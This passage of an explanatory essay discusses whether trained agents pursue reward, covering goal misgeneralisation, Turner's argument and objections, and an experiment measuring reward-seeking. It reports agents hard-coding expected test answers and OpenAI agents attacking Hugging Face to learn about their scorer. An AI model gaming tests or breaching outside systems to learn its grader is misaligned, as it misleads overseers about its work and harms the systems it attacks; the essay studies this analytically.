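The theorem on omitted attributes assumes that the agent maximizes the score. Maier and colleagues deny that training achieves this, and they divide the shortfall into three parts. Suppose the best conceivable program would have a loss of 0.10 in real use. The best program of the chosen size might have a loss of 0.13, because it is too small to match the ideal one. The program that does best on the training data might have a loss of 0.17 in real use, because the data are incomplete. Training might stop at a program with a loss of 0.20, because the search is imperfect.

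Incomplete data can also leave it unclear what the agent has learned to do. *Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay adapted from a 2019 talk, describes an imaginary agent that earns a reward for reaching the exit of a maze. In training, the exit door is always red. The agent then faces mazes with blue exits and red objects elsewhere. It may still find the exit, it may break down and walk into walls, or it may skilfully find its way to the red objects. Reaching exits and reaching red things earned the same reward in training, so the reward could not favour one over the other.

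*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar real case, in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level of a game. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

The essay's title refers to the difference between the reward that shaped an agent and the aim, if any, that the agent pursues (its "utility"). Evolution selected humans for reproducing, yet most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible. A bottle cap is the result of a lot of design work but pursues nothing. A trained agent could likewise pursue an aim that differs from its reward, or have no aim at all.

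### Whether agents pursue reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) goes further and argues that training usually won't make reward the agent's aim. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. An agent trained to eat pizza would fit this definition if it reliably chose getting the reward without eating pizza over eating pizza without getting the reward.

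He starts from how the update works. In the tidying example, the learning rule used the score only after the program had acted, so the score was never an input to the program's choices. On this view, reward strengthens whatever produced the behaviour, and the agent ends up with habits or aims that earned reward in training.

Turner added a note in 2023 saying that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and don't learn to predict what will happen next. This covers the update in the tidying example but leaves out many other agents. For example, a program that predicts the reward of each possible plan and carries out the one with the highest prediction does use reward to choose. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports a broader objection from the writer Gwern, that reward is the target for a wide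 range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

Language models raise a further difficulty for Turner. Before reinforcement learning begins, they have already been trained on a great deal of text about tests, graders and rewards. If a model reasons about what its grader will accept, and this earns a higher score, an ordinary policy-gradient update will make that reasoning more likely. Turner's account of the update would be correct, but training could still produce an agent that pursues reward.

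Cheating on software tests doesn't settle the dispute. An agent that hard-codes the expected answers may be pursuing a reward, trying to make the tests pass, or just repeating a trick that worked. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn about their scorer come closer to pursuing a score, but a test score is not the same as the reward used to train them.

A better experiment would change what an agent believes about its reward while keeping the task the same. Højmark and colleagues have developed a method that measures reward-seeking by giving models contrasting beliefs. For example, researchers could teach one copy of a model that graders favour short answers and another that graders favour long ones. If each copy changed its answers to match, even when the user had asked for something else, that would be evidence that the model was seeking reward.

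### What each view predicts

The dispute matters in practice because the two views predict different behaviour when the scoring changes.

| Case | If the agent pursues the score | If the score only shaped its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | Uses a new loophole once it understands it, and may change its behaviour when scoring stops | Repeats what earned reward in training, and ignores a new loophole unless it comes across it or already behaves in a way that exploits it |
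| Search over outputs | Returns the output with the highest score | The same, because the search itself compares the scores |
| Person who knows the rule | Changes tactics as soon as the rule changes | Keeps old habits for a while, or follows other aims such as learning the subject |

A search selects the highest-scoring output among those it considers, so we don't need to ask what the agent wants. Theorems about maximising a score therefore apply most directly to search, though only over the outputs considered. A trained agent may stop well short of the highest score because it never tried the behaviour that would earn it.

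People can aim for a score they have never received. Lazare Simmons began listing keywords after just one poor mark and a guess about the grader, and candidates for the Pearson test changed their templates when the detector changed. Both cases fit the first column. But people rarely want only a mark, and many students who could pad an essay don't.

It isn't clear what corresponds to reward in people. In slides on reinforcement learning and human agency, de Font Reaulx sets out two requirements that are in tension. Reward should be simple enough to come from innate signals, since it has to drive learning, but it should also be something of basic value that a person tries to achieve. A student can aim for an exam mark even though the mark isn't an innate signal, so we can learn little from the student's response to a marking rule about whether a program trained on the same marks would pursue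 them.
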